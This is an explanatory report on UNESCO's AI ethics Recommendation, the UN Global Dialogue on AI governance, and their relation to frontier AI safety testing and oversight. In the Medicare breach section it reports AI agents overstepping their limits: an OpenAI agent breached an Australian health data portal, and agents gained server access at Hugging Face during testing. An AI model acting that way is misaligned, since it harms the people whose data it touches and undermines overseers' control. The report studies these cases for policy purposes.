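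- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN "offers a distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

These are the co-chairs' own observations, which governments did not negotiate, and governments did not commit themselves to anything by attending. The co-chairs do not mention UNESCO or its standard in any of the four areas, though in the last they call for greater coherence among existing initiatives, and UNESCO runs several. The UN recognizes UNESCO's work most directly in its FAQ, which credits the Recommendation with establishing the first global ethical framework for AI and names the Observatory as one way to put it into practice.

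At the session, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building. The network revives at least part of an idea from the advisory body that states had not taken up in the Compact. He also pressed again for a global AI fund.

### Complaints about the Dialogue

One complaint is that two days of discussion produced little. The co-chairs had raised expectations. In April, López said the process would aim for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Tammsaar hoped that the Geneva meeting would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The four general observations that resulted fall well short of that. The underlying imbalance also remains. A month later, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*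 (2026) pointed out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are still mainly in the United States and China.

The UN responds that the Dialogue is deliberately not a negotiating forum. It says that a summary by the co-chairs lets every country take part equally, without the constraints of formal negotiation, and that the first session was only meant to lay a foundation. This is a reasonable defence of the format, particularly after the United States voted against the Panel's members. The UN also points to more than 350 entries on its Partnerships Hub, a website for voluntary projects connected to the Dialogue. This is weaker evidence, because the total combines commitments with announcements and initiatives.

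Before the session, *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (2026), by the human rights group Derechos Digitales, called for rigorous oversight based on human rights and for attention to AI's effects on workers and the environment. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 people met in Geneva the day after the session ended to discuss, among other things, how to build human rights priorities and benchmarks into what came next. The co-chairs' summary calls for respect for human rights, but its four areas of convergence do not name a treaty or standard for governments to measure themselves against. The Recommendation could have served as one such standard, since it puts human rights first among its values and almost every government had already accepted it.

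Civil society organisations have also asked for better access, including help with visas for participants from developing countries, more online and regional consultations, and plenary speaking slots, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They want more money for the UN's human rights office to monitor harm from AI. UNESCO's invitation-only consultation in April is open to the same criticism about access.

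At that consultation, the co-chairs stressed the need for further consultations, written submissions and money to broaden participation. The UN later paid for some participants from developing countries to travel, with support from a few donors, and it counted more than 1,000 organisations at the session. The attendance figures do not show whether the request for speaking slots was met.

### The next session

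The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have a harder task than their predecessors, because the resolution requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will inform the review of the Compact.

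These consultations are UNESCO's best opportunity to get the Recommendation into a text that governments themselves agree on, though UNESCO may have a smaller role in organising them. It remains in the joint secretariat, but the UN has described it and ITU as coordinators of the first session only, and the Dialogue is moving away from Geneva and ITU's summit. The other two offices in the secretariat report to the Secretary-General. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how much support to give the Dialogue, the capacity-building network and the proposed fund.

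## How does UNESCO's ethics work relate to efforts on frontier AI safety?

UNESCO's ethics work and frontier AI safety mostly deal with different parts of the problem. Frontier AI safety aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and much of the work is testing them. UNESCO helps governments prepare their laws, institutions and officials for AI. The Recommendation covers safety and human oversight in general terms, but UNESCO officials have rarely spoken about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and the Observatory does not test models for dangerous abilities.

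### What the frontier-safety initiatives produce

The first summit on frontier AI safety took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration there (UK government, 2023). *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) records that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. Governments and companies also agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release.

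Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute to do such testing, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The countries at Bletchley backed a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio led the review and now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. By then their scope had broadened a good deal and moved towards UNESCO's subjects. The New Delhi meeting was called the AI Impact Summit, and UN India (2026) listed more than 30 UN events there, on subjects such as agriculture and health. UNESCO and the Indian government launched India's readiness report alongside the summit, according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*.

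The summits produce declarations and promises from companies, and the Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose models can do and how they might cause harm. The institutes' work has no counterpart on the Observatory. Their staff test a particular model to find out, for example, whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack, and the developer can then change the model or delay its release. UNESCO has also examined what language models produce, but to study bias against women.

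The institutes also have a weakness, because the companies at Bletchley volunteered to support independent testing and can therefore decide how much to show them.

### Safety in the Recommendation

UNESCO's member states included safety in the Recommendation. It says that everyone involved with an AI system should prevent "unwanted harms" and "vulnerabilities to attack" throughout the system's life cycle, which it defines as starting with research. People may hand over control in limited contexts, but the Recommendation states that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

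The provision against social scoring and mass surveillance is firmer, as is the one that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". When states adopted this text, Inter Press Service pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. Governments can evidently accept such a rule without intending to change what they do.

The Recommendation offers much less on highly capable models. The only specific measure under its safety principle is better access to good data for training and validating models, with privacy protection. This would help with a diagnostic tool that fails because it was trained on data from the wrong patients, but not much with an agent that breaks into a server, which may reflect skill rather than poor data. The Recommendation sets no capability threshold at which a developer should stop, and it provides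 no procedure for testing dangerous abilities or guidance on containing a model during tests.

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers little of frontier AI safety, partly because states adopted it a year before the release of ChatGPT. They also confined it to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", with particular attention to education, science, culture and communication. UNESCO (2021) lists "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, among the issues AI raises, and adds that in the long term AI "could challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency". This last point is the closest the passage comes to the loss of control that worries safety researchers, but it concerns human dignity and self-understanding, not a system that evades its operators.

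UNESCO's general principles still apply to today's models because member states deliberately avoided a fixed definition of AI. A developer that took the principle of human oversight seriously would have to do much of what safety researchers ask, but would need to find instructions for doing it elsewhere.

### What UNESCO's officials have said about frontier risk

Most statements by UNESCO's officials concern inequality, discrimination and human rights. In Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025), Gabriela Ramos, who had led UNESCO's work on the Recommendation, warned that digital tools could "deepen inequality, automate discrimination and erode democratic values". She mentioned that AI was speeding up synthetic biology, but did not mention that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. She wrote that "the real question is not what AI can do" but whether people are ready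 to guide it. What AI can do is a central question for safety institutes. Ramos was campaigning to become UNESCO's Director-General at the time, and her silence on severe risks does not prove that she dismissed them.

In New Delhi, UNESCO warned that as capabilities advance "we risk losing sight of the human values" that should guide them, according to UNESCO's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Speakers at its 20 February session, "Humanity in the Loop: Balancing Innovation and Ethics in the Age of AI", rejected the idea that the two needed balancing, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026). Tawfik Jelassi, an assistant director-general, argued that ethics and innovation reinforce each other because people trust and use ethical systems more. He saw the tension as one between innovation and regulation.

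The moderator, UNESCO's Mariagrazia Squicciarini, was more favourable to regulation, saying she knew of no study showing that it had made the pharmaceutical industry less innovative or productive. Her comparison supports a stricter policy than anyone from UNESCO proposed that day. Regulators generally keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows it is safe enough, and some participants at Bletchley had suggested the same rule for AI models.

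Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, named "the existential risks of losing control of very powerful AI models" as a problem that countries cannot solve alone. Squicciarini agreed strongly on the need for a global approach, then asked Jelassi about putting people at the centre of AI. Jelassi returned to Benifei's remarks on peace, recalled UNESCO's founding mission and described remote villages in southern Africa where UNESCO had set up community radio. Neither Squicciarini nor Jelassi disputed or discussed the danger Benifei had described.

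Virginia Dignum, a professor who belongs to UNESCO's network AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, was sceptical of one idea behind much frontier-safety work. Speaking for herself, she said that the concept of artificial general intelligence, a system more capable than people, gives power to the companies that claim they will build it.

Similar language came up at the UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September 2026. UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, and delegates discussed bringing AI development into line with safety requirements, according to Xinhua. After a closed meeting of more than 60 ministers and other representatives, UNESCO, Saudi Arabia and the research centre ICAIRE issued a joint statement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) describes the statement as a call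 for cooperation on ethics.

The clearest statement on frontier risk came that same week from UNESCO's Director-General, El-Enany. He told the news agency AFP that AI could get out of control if nobody intervened, according to Noovo Info's *L'UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l'IA* (2026). He wanted UNESCO to be "a true moderator in this global debate", according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026), but he did not propose tests or limits for the most capable models.

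Other UN officials have gone further than UNESCO. Earlier in September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" and demanded "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety. He planned to write to AI companies about it, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). Türk's office is no more technical than UNESCO, so a lack of engineers cannot fully explain UNESCO's caution.

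The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its February 2026 conference at UNESCO in Paris, but providing the venue does not show that UNESCO endorses the association's views. The programme also covered more than frontier safety. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* (2026) describes a panel on political bias in language models, AI-generated video and an index of AI and human rights.

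### Do the two efforts complement each other?

There is a good case that UNESCO's ethics work and frontier AI safety efforts complement each other. A test of whether a model can write malicious code will not reveal that a welfare office is wrongly cutting off people's benefits with much simpler software. UNESCO also reaches far more countries than the safety institutes do. It had 194 member states in September 2026, according to The Tablet's *Pope's visit will be 'crucial moment' for AI policy, says Unesco* (2026), and El-Enany said it was helping more than 80 governments prepare for AI. Most countries have no safety institute, and if an institute elsewhere found a dangerous flaw, these countries would still need officials and laws to act on the warning. The participants at Bletchley agreed that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on present harms.

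One objection is that UNESCO's ethics work does not restrain the companies building the most capable models. Those companies are concentrated in a few countries, and a readiness assessment of Senegal or Chile gives neither government influence over them. The Recommendation is addressed to companies as well as states, but UNESCO cannot make a company follow it. A government might also mistake a good readiness report for protection against risks that the assessors never examined.

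The critics are right about restraint, but the same objection applies to much of frontier safety. The commitments at Bletchley were voluntary, and several participants there said governments would eventually have to put them into law. The institutes have an advantage over UNESCO because they have access to models and employ staff who can test them. UNESCO helps countries write laws, which can bind developers, but a law in a small market may do little to change how a foreign company trains its models. UNESCO's work is therefore a useful addition to frontier safety where the harm depends on how a country uses AI, though it is a poor substitute where the danger arises before release or comes from abroad.

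### A different kind of observatory

Seven months before UNESCO opened its Observatory, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more ambitious body with a similar name. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although the new body would have to work much faster. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs published the proposal but did not adopt it as its own position.

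The proposed body would have run a global database of AI incidents in a standard format, including cases where AI helped someone create a dangerous pathogen. It would also have kept a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, ideally with rules giving outsiders access to the models. Its other tasks were to collect data on the industry, study AI's effects on areas such as jobs and education, draft model laws and publish an annual report. It might also have offered incentives for whistleblowers. It would have had formal links to several organisations, including UNESCO.

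UNESCO's Observatory does some of this work, including policy research and incident statistics. But it examines countries, whereas Mulgan and colleagues wanted a body that would also examine systems and events. The UN has since assigned the annual report to its scientific panel. The largest remaining differences are the register and the access to models, which companies would also be most likely to resist.

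Even the body that Mulgan and colleagues proposed would have left regulation to governments. They complained that "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians. They argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, a point that applies to a biased hiring tool as much as to a frontier model.

### Four tools and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

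The table gives the author's analysis of what four tools would probably have recorded. It is not the finding of an investigation.

| Tool | What it would have recorded | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness assessment | Whether Australian law protected health data, and which ministry was responsible for AI | The breach, and everything about the agent |
| Ethical impact assessment | Whom the agent might harm, who would answer for it and how people could seek redress | Harm to systems that the agent had no business touching |
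| Model test | Whether the agent would break into a protected system to finish a task | Behaviour that appears only outside the test |
| Incident-reporting law | The date of the breach, the data involved and what OpenAI did about it | Incidents that the developer did not notice or that fell outside the law's definition |

Only the model test and the impact assessment could have led OpenAI to change the agent beforehand. The test was more likely to do so, because an impact assessment starts from a system's intended use. It is also unclear who in Australia would have carried out an impact assessment, since UNESCO's procedure is mainly for public authorities considering their own systems, and this agent belonged to someone else.

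Testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI's agents had run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and gained full access to one of them. Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents with agents during testing, according to Euronews.

A reporting law with a short deadline would have done the most to shorten the three-month delay, if it covered breaches with minor effects. But a US law might have required OpenAI to report only to American officials. Australia would then have needed either its own law that applied to OpenAI or an international arrangement for sharing reports. A readiness assessment could have revealed that gap beforehand, if the assessors had asked about foreign developers.

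### The American withdrawal

The United States, home to OpenAI and several of its main rivals, is about to leave UNESCO. The Trump administration announced the decision in July 2025, accusing UNESCO of bias against Israel and of promoting divisive social and cultural causes. Noovo Info reported in September 2026 that the departure was due to take effect on 31 December, and this had not changed by early December.

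The United States was not a member when UNESCO drew up the Recommendation either. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) lists it as an observer at the negotiations, which 102 member states attended. The United States rejoined in 2023, so Ramos was wrong to write that all 194 member states had adopted the text.

The withdrawal has almost no legal effect on American developers, because the Recommendation never bound them. The political effect is larger, because UNESCO loses American money and a regular channel to the government best placed to regulate several leading developers. El-Enany said that UNESCO's leadership talks directly to the largest AI companies, which may preserve some contact but does not replace the government's support. The withdrawal also weakens the argument from UNESCO's wide membership, since the much smaller Bletchley summit included both the United States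 and China.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

António Guterres's proposals at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 were much closer to frontier safety than to UNESCO's assessments. He urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

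The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks. He named the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel as the means of building that cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). UNESCO could take part in this work through the Dialogue's joint secretariat, but the Observatory has no experience running a testing regime.

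Some of the principles are already in the Recommendation. Guterres told the Council that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions. This is stricter than the rule UNESCO's members accepted in 2021, which allows exceptions. He also wanted governments to hold AI companies accountable as they do makers of aircraft and medicines, which would require binding law.

The Bridgetown Call to Action, the Barbados summit's own appeal, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, which is closer to UNESCO's usual work. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office, and governments have not yet agreed to meet it.
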